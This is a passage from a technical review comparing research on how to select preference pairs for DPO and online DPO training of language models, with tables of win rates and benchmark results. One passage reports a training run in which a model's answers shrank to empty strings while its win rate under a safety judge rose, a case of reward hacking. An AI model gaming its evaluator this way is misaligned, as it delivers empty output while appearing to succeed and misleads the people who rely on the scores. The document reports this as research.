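The selected pairs beat random ones by about a point on every dataset. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but the direction is consistent. On Skywork, a random 10% of the data also beat the full dataset, so outperforming the full dataset doesn't show that a subset was well chosen.

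Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the same kinds of subset. Models trained on the selected pairs were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate on RewardBench than models trained on random pairs, although the full dataset was still better in three of four cases. The selected responses were somewhat longer than average, but length explains little of the gain. Taking the longest 10% of Skywork pairs raised accuracy from 71.9% to 73.0%, while the implicit-margin rule raised it to 75.9%. Qi and colleagues don't report whether the chosen responses in the selected pairs were also of higher quality.

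The theory that a small gap produces a large gradient doesn't describe the experiment well, because the gaps come from a different model. The model being trained starts by giving every pair the same weight.

The rule probably doesn't select borderline cases either. It ranks negative margins lowest, so if the Llama 3 model's margins contradict more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a contradicted label. That much disagreement is likely, since an independent reward model's scores contradicted 20% to 30% of the labels in similar datasets.

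Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the most negative implicit margins were among the most harmful, and one of Qi's results fits this. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% of SHP was 62.8% accurate, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. The lowest 5% may contain too many wrong labels. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that gave 73.3% accuracy.

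### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Six months earlier, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, had recommended dropping the pairs that Qi's rule keeps. They measured a pair's difficulty by leaving it out of the training data and counting how many training steps a model needs before its implicit margin on that pair stays above 0.4. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in a similar order across ten runs with different training data.

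Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues selected data with a measure that takes less. They randomly split the dataset in half three times, each time training a model on each half and computing its DPO loss on the other. A high loss means a small or negative implicit margin. They then trained on the 50% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest losses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.1% for Mistral-7B-SFT, compared with 15.1% for DPO on all pairs, and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B-SFT, compared with 18.2%.

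These gains are probably overstated. The results for ordinary DPO came from another paper, while Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method. The benchmark comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a random half of the data. Their training curves partly fill this gap, since a model that gets pairs in random order has seen a random half by the midpoint. All four models did better with easy pairs than with random ones, and their win rates fell when training reached the difficult pairs.

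The quality of the chosen responses doesn't seem to explain the result. Gao and colleagues compared the chosen responses in easy, medium and difficult pairs using scores from GPT-4 and a reward model, and found that the score distributions for the three groups overlapped heavily.

**Model size.** To test whether the difficulty a model can handle depends on its size, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs, ordered from easy to difficult. Performance peaked after about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Larger models could therefore benefit from harder pairs. The peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, so the percentages are approximate.

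Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs are correctly labelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. But reversing all those labels wouldn't help even if 30% were wrong, because it would make the other 70% wrong. A fairer test reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which raised win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points.

Their examples suggest a mixture of difficult pairs and unreliable labels. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but required skills such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Labels looked less reliable at the extreme. One prompt asked only for punctuation, but the chosen response added a long description of a ferry route along the Pacific coast.

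Dropping difficult pairs can also remove useful training data. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, was 40.7 before preference training, 30.4 after ordinary DPO and 14.5 after training on the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead gave a score of 28.6. Part of the fall came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also blame the loss of maths problems, which tend to be among the difficult pairs.

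### Measuring a pair's influence

An implicit margin shows how a model ranks a pair but not whether training on the pair would improve the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the improvement itself. The obvious way is to train with and without the pair and compare the loss on a validation set, but doing this for 5,000 pairs takes 5,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the difference from gradients:

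influence ≈ ∇L(validation set) · ∇ℓ(pair)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step that reduces the pair's loss also reduces the validation loss. The full formula includes a matrix of second derivatives, which Zhang and colleagues leave out because it is too expensive to compute. For DPO, the influence becomes

β(1 − σ(m)) · ⟨v, ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)⟩

The vector v is the average direction in which the validation pairs would move the model, with each pair weighted as in training. A pair has high influence if the model hasn't learned it yet and the pair pushes the model in the direction of v.

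Both parts of the formula depend on the model, so the same pair can help one model and hurt another. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and the longer one is preferred in 60 of 100 validation pairs. Before preference training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to 30 for longer responses and 20 for shorter ones. A training pair in which the longer response is preferred therefore has positive influence.

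Now suppose a model has learned an implicit margin of 1 in favour of longer responses. Each of the 60 pairs it ranks correctly has a weight of 0.27, and each of the other 40 has a weight of 0.73. The weights total 16 and 29 respectively, so the validation set pulls towards shorter responses, and the same training pair has negative influence.

Zhang and colleagues computed influences for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third. The loss on test pairs rose with the lowest third and fell steadily only with the middle third. With the highest third, it fell and then rose, apparently because the model overfitted to a narrow set of pairs. They conclude that pairs with medium influence are the most useful, since a validation set represents people's preferences imperfectly.

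Computing the influences took ten hours for a model with about a billion parameters, so they replaced the influences with two measures that take five minutes. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both measures. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's own starting point.

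| Model | Share kept | Full dataset | Random | Reward-model filter | Medium influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

The influence method beat a random sample of the same size by 7 to 12 points, the clearest advantage over random selection for any informativeness measure. Selecting data with an external reward model, which doesn't depend on the model being trained, achieved about 3 to 8 of those points. The remaining gain is the best evidence that fitting data to the model helps. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the influence method's cut-offs, and random selection has nothing to tune. They also don't report the quality of the chosen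 responses.

Most of the discarded pairs were less useful rather than harmful. Training on them alone still gave AlpacaEval win rates of 61.2% for Llama and 58.3% for Qwen. Training on the pairs the method selected also often beat training on the full dataset, even when Zhang and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the validation labels. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from removing extreme pairs rather than from the preferences recorded in the validation set.

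It is less clear how much the best data vary between models. The selections for two Pythia models overlapped more than selections for models from different families, as we would expect if informative pairs drive the gains. But Qi and colleagues got similar results when they computed the implicit margins with Gemma 2 or Tülu 3 models instead of Llama 3. The reward models' accuracy was 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% with Llama 3 margins. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking, though slightly less than from its own. Much of what makes a pair useful therefore seems to be common to many models.

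### Training on prompts with high preference variance

Guo and colleagues select prompts instead of pairs, using PVar, which is high when a reward model gives some of the model's sampled responses clearly higher scores than others. They trained separately on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half, each time pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

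| Model and prompts | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-PVar prompts beat random ones by 1.9 points on average. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so the consistent order across rows is stronger evidence than the result in any single row.

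The experiment can't separate informativeness from margin or chosen quality. With best-and-worst pairs, doubling the spread of rewards for a prompt doubles both the margin and the chosen response's lead over the average response. But Guo and colleagues also compared PVar with selecting prompts with the largest reward gaps. PVar scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, so it may capture something that the largest gap misses.

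In their most striking result, training Llama on only the pairs for the top 10% of prompts by PVar gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for all pairs. The raw win rates were 37.0% and 36.4%. The experiment used UltraFeedback's original pairs, whose labels they describe as human, although GPT-4 supplied them.

These differences are about the size of the standard errors, and the experiment did not include a random 10% of the data for comparison. The Skywork results show that such a control matters. Guo's result is good evidence that a tenth of the data can be enough, but not that PVar is needed to select it.

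### Do small-margin and large-margin advice conflict?

Studies that seem to disagree about margins often use different ones, or apply them at different stages.

| Study | Stage | Margin | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Before labelling | Implicit, ignoring sign | Smallest |
| Khaki and colleagues | After scoring | External | Largest |
| Deng and colleagues | After labelling | External and implicit | Largest |
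| Gao and colleagues | After labelling | Implicit, on held-out pairs | Largest half |
| Zhang and colleagues | After labelling | Implicit, with a validation measure | Middle |
| Qi and colleagues | After labelling | Implicit, from another model | Lowest, including negative |

Yang's advice is compatible with Khaki's, because a pair can have a small implicit margin under the model being trained and a wide margin under an external reward model. Developers can therefore buy labels for pairs with small implicit margins and then keep those with wide external ones. Huang and colleagues' alignment potential combines the two margins in this way. In Zhang's experiments, Llama scored 80.9% on AlpacaEval and Qwen 71.1% when pairs were selected by alignment potential, compared with 75.9% and 64.1% when they were selected at random.

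The stage of training may also matter. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier method by Muldrew and colleagues favoured large margins before labelling, and attribute this to training that began from a base model with very few labels.

Gao's rule keeps the easiest pairs, while Zhang's discards them. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Gao and colleagues also found that performance fell when they kept only the very easiest pairs.

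Qi's rule favours labelled pairs with negative implicit margins, while Gao's and Deng's rules remove many or all of them. A large DPO weight is a poor reason to keep these pairs. Zhang found that influence rose with the implicit margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for the small Llama model, so pairs with negative margins tended to hurt performance on the validation set even though they had the largest weights. Qi's consistent lead over random selection suggests that some of these pairs are still worth keeping, but given the sharp drop at 5%, the most negative ones are probably not worth keeping unless someone has checked their labels.

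## Whether online DPO works through diversity, fresh samples or quality

If a pair's value depends on the model being trained, a fixed dataset becomes less suitable as the model changes. In each round of online DPO, developers sample responses from the current model, label them and train on the new pairs.

Compared with training on UltraFeedback, a single round of online DPO changes at least four things. All responses come from the current model instead of a pool of 17 models. They usually vary less, since samples from one model tend to resemble each other. Their quality depends on the model, so a weak model's samples are worse than the UltraFeedback responses and a strong model's are better. The external margin usually narrows, because two samples from one model seldom differ as much as an answer from GPT-4 and one from Alpaca-7B. When online DPO works better than training on a fixed dataset,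 any of these changes could be the reason.

### Two rounds in four orders

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback or on-policy pairs in each round. The on-policy pairs were two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, sampled from the current model. PairRM labelled all the data.

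Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change over the round in brackets.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
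| On-policy | – | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Llama always gained more from its own (on-policy) responses. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from the off-policy data, but after one round of training on that data, it gained four times as much from its own responses. Zephyr reached 33.28 with off-policy data first and 22.22 with on-policy data first. When the off-policy data came first, the on-policy responses came from a model that had already improved. Phi-2 did better with off-policy data throughout, but its scores were all within 2.3 points of each other.

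Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces responses the labeller likes, so it needs diverse data to learn what those responses look like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality data. They place Llama in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 in the first stage throughout, and Zephyr on the boundary.

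### A control set from Llama

Comparing on-policy with off-policy data can't test this explanation because the two differ in too many ways, so Sun and colleagues built a third dataset for Zephyr. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labeled them with PairRM. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr but, like on-policy pairs, come from a single model.

| Training data | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Gain after one round of off-policy data |
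|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback responses | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama's responses | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.58 | 12.51 |

The Llama responses were of higher quality than the UltraFeedback ones. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly picked Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time, after correcting for length. Yet in the first round, the Llama responses helped Zephyr less than half as much as the UltraFeedback ones did. They also helped no more than Zephyr's own responses, although Llama was a much stronger model. Both results count against the simplest form of the chosen-quality explanation.

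In the second round, both single-model datasets did much better than the UltraFeedback responses. Zephyr's own responses led Llama's by four points, although Llama still had the higher win rate of the two models. This suggests that fresh samples have some advantage beyond their quality. However, the lead exists only after the length correction, since the raw win rates were 36.9% with Zephyr's own responses and 37.0% with Llama's.

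### What the diversity measure captures

Sun and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's first-round advantage to its greater diversity, which they measure as

D = average over pairs of [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)]

where π is the model being trained. They tracked this number while training three models. It fluctuated widely for the UltraFeedback pairs but stayed close to zero for the Llama pairs, so they concluded that the UltraFeedback pairs were more diverse.

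The measure doesn't compare the texts, so a sonnet and a limerick with the same probability would contribute zero. The differences are also signed, so one pair with a difference of +200 and another with −200 average to zero. Like the implicit reward, the measure depends heavily on length. If every token has a log-probability of −1, the log-probabilities of a 300-token response and a 100-token one differ by 200, whatever their content.

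During training, the measure also tracks the implicit margin m. From the definition of the implicit reward,

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = m/β + log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)

The reference terms don't change during a round, so any change on a given pair comes from m. Sun and colleagues used β = 0.01, so an implicit margin of only 1 shifts the difference by 100. The swings on UltraFeedback may therefore have occurred because its pairs were easier to tell apart, or because their lengths varied more from batch to batch.

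At least three other explanations remain for Zephyr's large first gain, the first of which is length. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 824 characters at the start, 1,903 after a round on UltraFeedback, and 1,278 after a round on its own responses. A model that writes short answers has few long ones to learn from when it trains on its own responses. The length correction reduces the judge's bias towards long answers, but a longer answer can also be more complete. Llama's answers already averaged 1,924 characters, and a round on UltraFeedback shortened them to 1,605.

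A wider external margin could also explain the gain, since UltraFeedback pairs often match a strong model against a weak one. The mix of generators might also help, because the pairs don't all contrast the same two styles. Using many generators is a form of candidate diversity, but it also affects length and margin. The control set shows that something other than quality mattered in the first round, but not that it was diversity.

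### A boundary score that measures quality

Sun and colleagues use a boundary score to decide whether a model needs on-policy or off-policy data. They take two responses of each type to each prompt and use PairRM to compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one. The score is the share of comparisons that the on-policy responses win. (One of their captions gives the opposite ratio, which doesn't fit their algorithm or conclusions.) They recommend off-policy data when the score is below 0.5 and on-policy data when it is above. Scoring 2,000 prompts takes about 3% of the computation of one training epoch.

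The score is based on an ideal model that would give one response a higher probability than another whenever the labeller prefers it. A model is closer to this ideal the more closely its ranking matches the labeller's. The derivation also relies on the assumption that a model always gives its own samples a higher probability than other models' responses, which held in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Under this assumption, the model's ranking agrees with the labeller's exactly when the labeller prefers the model's own (on-policy) response.

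The score correctly predicted the better dataset in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. The exception was Zephyr after one round on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 predicted that on-policy data would be better, but it gained 8.52 points from off-policy data and 5.46 from on-policy data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the on-policy responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the off-policy ones under the AlpacaEval judge. PairRM and that judge therefore ranked the two datasets in opposite order.

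The boundary score measures which responses PairRM rates higher, not how diverse they are. Its success therefore supports a simpler rule that needs no stages, which is to train on whichever source has the better responses. The main evidence against this rule is the Llama control set, for which Sun and colleagues don't report a boundary score.

The score also failed with SLiC-HF, another way to train on preference pairs. Llama scored 0.66 after a round of off-policy data, but on-policy data then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. More off-policy data instead left it at 28.2%. With DPO, off-policy data followed by on-policy data had raised Llama's win rate to 40.6%, so the best data can depend on the loss as well as the model.

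### Online DPO with fixed chosen responses

Pan and colleagues studied a version of online DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed in advance and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. They prove that this method is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient. When β is small and the model hasn't moved far from the reference, every pair's weight is close to 0.5. The rejected part of the gradient is then half the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples, and that average is always zero. For example, suppose a model gives response A a probability of 80% and B 20%. If it samples A, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's raw score is 0.2, and if it samples B, the gradient is −0.8. Weighted by how often each occurs, these add up to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. What remains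 is

∇L ≈ (β/2) · ∇[SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The second term is a small penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

Pan and colleagues tested this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using the best of five responses to each prompt as the chosen one. On UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 35.8%, averaged over three runs. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, online DPO reached 19.0% and fine-tuning 18.7%. Fine-tuning achieved more than 90% of online DPO's gain on both datasets, so good chosen responses were enough for most of the improvement, and fresh rejected responses added little.

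In some tests, rejected responses from a fixed dataset helped more than those used in online DPO. The model trained offline on Pan's best-over-worst pairs, which have the same chosen responses, did about as well as online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but averaged 71.2 on the four other benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for online DPO and 68.1 for fine-tuning. The worst responses came from other sources, so their part of the gradient didn't cancel out.

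The approximation also weakens as training proceeds. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of each token in a 400-token chosen response by 0.1. The response's implicit reward is then 4. If the rejected response's implicit reward is still zero, the pair's weight in DPO falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, whereas fine-tuning would keep training on the chosen response at full weight.

Delta learning shows why the result doesn't extend to DPO in general. Geng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mediocre responses made a model worse, but DPO that paired the same responses with even weaker ones improved it. Fine-tuning worked for Pan and colleagues because their chosen responses were much better than what the starting model wrote. In most online DPO, the current model writes both responses, so there is no fixed set of better answers to imitate, and the model can improve only because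 the labeller picks the better of its samples.

### Adding a few on-policy pairs

Pan and colleagues also replaced a small part of an offline dataset with on-policy pairs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward. If it beat the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise it replaced the rejected response.

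With the best chosen responses, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. GSM8K rose by about a point, and TruthfulQA fell by about two. With medium-quality chosen responses, the same replacements raised the win rate from 26.7% to 27.7% and 27.4%, a gain of about one point. Pan and colleagues mistakenly compare these results with 25.8%, which was their win rate for low-quality chosen responses.

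They conclude that on-policy data can add to the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. Still, a gain of almost five points from a tenth of the pairs is surprisingly large. A wider margin is an unlikely cause, because the best of eight samples probably scored higher than the low-quality response it replaced. The gain could come from fresh samples or from adding another generator to the mix. The reported reward statistics are identical with and without the on-policy pairs, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

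### Coverage can improve with each round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, theorize that fresh samples help by providing the right kind of variety. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and compare how much these features vary under the sampling model, which generates the data, and under the ideal model that training aims for. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number for which the ideal model's variance is at most C times the sampling model's variance in every direction of feature space. A lower C means better coverage.

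If the ideal model uses bullet points in half its responses, the variance of that feature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model that uses them in 1% of responses has a variance of about 0.01, so C is about 25, and few of its pairs show whether bullet points are better. If one round of training raises the share to 20%, the variance becomes 0.16 and C falls to 1.6. The next batch of the same size contains far more information about that preference.

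Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen round after round. With large enough batches, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round of online DPO. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labelled pairs needed to get within a distance ε of the ideal model is

- offline, in the worst case: C/ε²
- online: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

C is the starting model's coverage coefficient for the worst model within distance R of the ideal one, and R is also the maximum distance between the ideal model and the starting model. If C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 offline and about 3,900 online. Poor coverage increases the data offline training needs for every gain in precision, but it affects online training mainly in the early rounds.

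The guarantee requires each batch to be larger than a threshold that grows with C. A starting model that almost never writes the kind of response people prefer would need a very large first batch. This could explain why Zephyr and Phi-2 did badly with their own samples at first, since responses from other models may have covered the preferred kinds better. If so, the diversity that matters is variety in the features that preferences depend on, and general variety may not help. But nobody measured coverage in Sun's experiments, which would require knowing which features matter.

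The theory assumes that a model's preferences are a linear function of known features and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also keeps the original reference model in every round, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced it with the latest model. Kim and colleagues warn against this because the effects of the reward accumulate, so that after K perfect rounds the model has moved as far as if the rewards were K times as large. Replacing the reference model restrains training less, which may explain some of the second-round gains. But Sun and colleagues did this in all four orders, so it doesn't explain the differences between on-policy and off-policy data.

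Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to sample every direction in feature space adequately. This method does not depend on the starting model's coverage and needs only two rounds. But designing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

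### Sampling for contrast

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how fast DPO converges without sampling noise. With pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T, or about 0.005 after ten steps. With their own sampler, DPO converges quadratically, so once the error is small, one step can reduce it from about 0.01 to 0.0001.

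The sampler mixes uniform pairs with contrasting pairs, in which one response is more likely to have a high reward and the other a low one. The combined weight of a pair whose rewards differ by z is

2 + e^z + e^(−z)

This equals one divided by the slope of the sigmoid at z. For a pair with a wide margin, the preference probability is near 0 or 1, so an error in the model's margin barely changes it and produces only a small correction. The extra weight makes up for this. Rewards in the analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the widest possible margin gives a weight of 5.1, compared with 4 for a tie. The theory therefore supports mixing in somewhat more contrasting pairs, which is a much weaker recommendation than training only on the best and worst responses.

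In Shi and colleagues' analysis, on-policy sampling has no advantage of its own, because ordinary DPO and on-policy DPO both correspond to uniform sampling, each over its own set of responses. This is consistent with the coverage theory. Better coverage helps because data are limited, whereas Shi's main results assume exact gradients, which amounts to unlimited data.

When the true rewards are unknown, the sampler can use implicit rewards. A practical version, which combines the outputs of different models as it generates text, improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset and by 5.4% on a set of general prompts. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset, so part of these gains may come from fresh samples rather than contrast.

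### Random pairs as a baseline

If fresh samples are already informative, selecting among them may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with an active rule during online DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its sampled responses. From these prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins and sends them to the labeller.

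The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5, and each also judged the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 comparisons. With judges from the GPT-5 family, it won all six, by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

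Active selection did prevent some failures. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether a model had lost general ability. The table gives the results for Gemma-2B, averaged over three runs.

| Task and judge | Random: win rate | Random: accuracy change | Active: win rate | Active: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | −9.6 | 75.9% | +0.1 |
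| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9% | −12.4 | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 73.6% | +0.3 | 72.7% | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | +0.3 | 65.1% | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 92.9% | +1.3 | 81.6% | +1.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 70.3% | +1.3 | 68.7% | +0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 77.3% | +1.2 | 62.1% | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 53.0% | −9.6 | 56.0% | −9.4 |

The large average losses have standard deviations of 14 to 17 points, which suggests that one run in three collapsed while the others were mostly fine. Active selection prevented these collapses on harmlessness but not on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama-3.2-3B run even collapsed under active selection when none did under random selection. With three runs per setting, chance could explain much of this.

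In one run that collapsed, Gemma-2B's responses to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. The judge was Beaver, a reward model for safety, and an empty response contains nothing harmful.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because it provides "cheap diversity" from a pool of responses that already suits the model. They didn't measure the diversity of the selected pairs, so this is a guess. Random selection may instead do well because the selection rule it was compared with is flawed. Yang and colleagues had already found that labelling the pairs with the largest implicit margins worked worse than labelling random ones. The uncertainty estimate also adds up log-probabilities over all tokens, so it favours prompts with long answers.

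Other selection rules may still beat random selection. Deng and colleagues improved their online results by keeping only a quarter of the pairs, which they selected after labelling, when the external margin was known.

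## Whether the answer depends on which gain is measured

Most experiments so far score a trained model by how often a judge prefers its answers, but a model can improve on that measure while getting worse in other ways. For example, Gemma-2B's win rate under a safety judge rose while its responses shrank to nothing. If one property of the data raises judged helpfulness and another raises benchmark accuracy or safety, some of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in what they measured.

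### Judged helpfulness and benchmark accuracy

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested three fine-tuned models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. It measured their win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and their accuracy on 19 benchmarks with known answers. The table shows the change in points.

| Starting model fine-tuned on | Judged win rate | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
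|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, but the losses in world knowledge are not. A study that reported only the judged win rate would have found large gains and missed those losses.

The evidence that gains come from the quality of the chosen responses also depends on the measure. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen responses helped far more than worsening the rejected ones on AlpacaEval 2, but the difference was smaller on four other benchmarks. Geng and colleagues, who attribute gains to the margin between chosen and rejected responses, relied mainly on benchmarks. The effect of chosen-response quality therefore seems strongest when a judge compares whole answers, perhaps because high-scoring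 responses also have the completeness and polish that judges like.

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of preference pairs that predict each kind of gain separately. They sorted pairs into buckets by one property at a time and trained a model on each bucket. For each model, they recorded how far its general benchmark scores fell and how much better it ranked held-out preference pairs.

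One property was the reference margin, which is how much more probability per token the starting model assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Benchmark scores fell by 0.08 points in the bucket with margins closest to zero, compared with 0.84 in the fourth bucket, while ranking accuracy rose by 3.33 points in both. Another property was how closely a pair's vocabulary matched that of general-capability data. Ranking accuracy rose by 3.80 points in the least similar bucket and 2.61 in the fourth, while benchmark scores fell by about the same amount (0.95 and 0.84). Because the reference margin depends on the model being trained, the margin result is some evidence that choosing data to suit the model protects its existing abilities, even where it doesn't improve alignment.

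### Safety and data from several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, argue that using responses from several models makes DPO worse for safety. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, half of them from a safety dataset. They then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they built the preference pairs. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models.

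| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen response | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from 6 models | Worst from 6 models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's original choice | Dataset's original rejection | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
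| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

When Wang and colleagues applied the same rules to UltraFeedback prompts, the choice of rule hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. Each model's average over five tests varied by at most two points across rules.

The researchers attribute this result to superficial cues in the preference data. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of response apart with almost no errors. A model can reduce its loss on such data by learning to write more like GPT-4o and less like itself, without learning which requests to refuse. When both responses came from the model itself, the best and worst were harder to tell apart, and the loss fell slowly.

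However, Wang and colleagues couldn't find the cue. One model trained on human-chosen responses paired with its own had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two kinds of response, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, the standard error is about 5 points, so none of these controls clearly helped.

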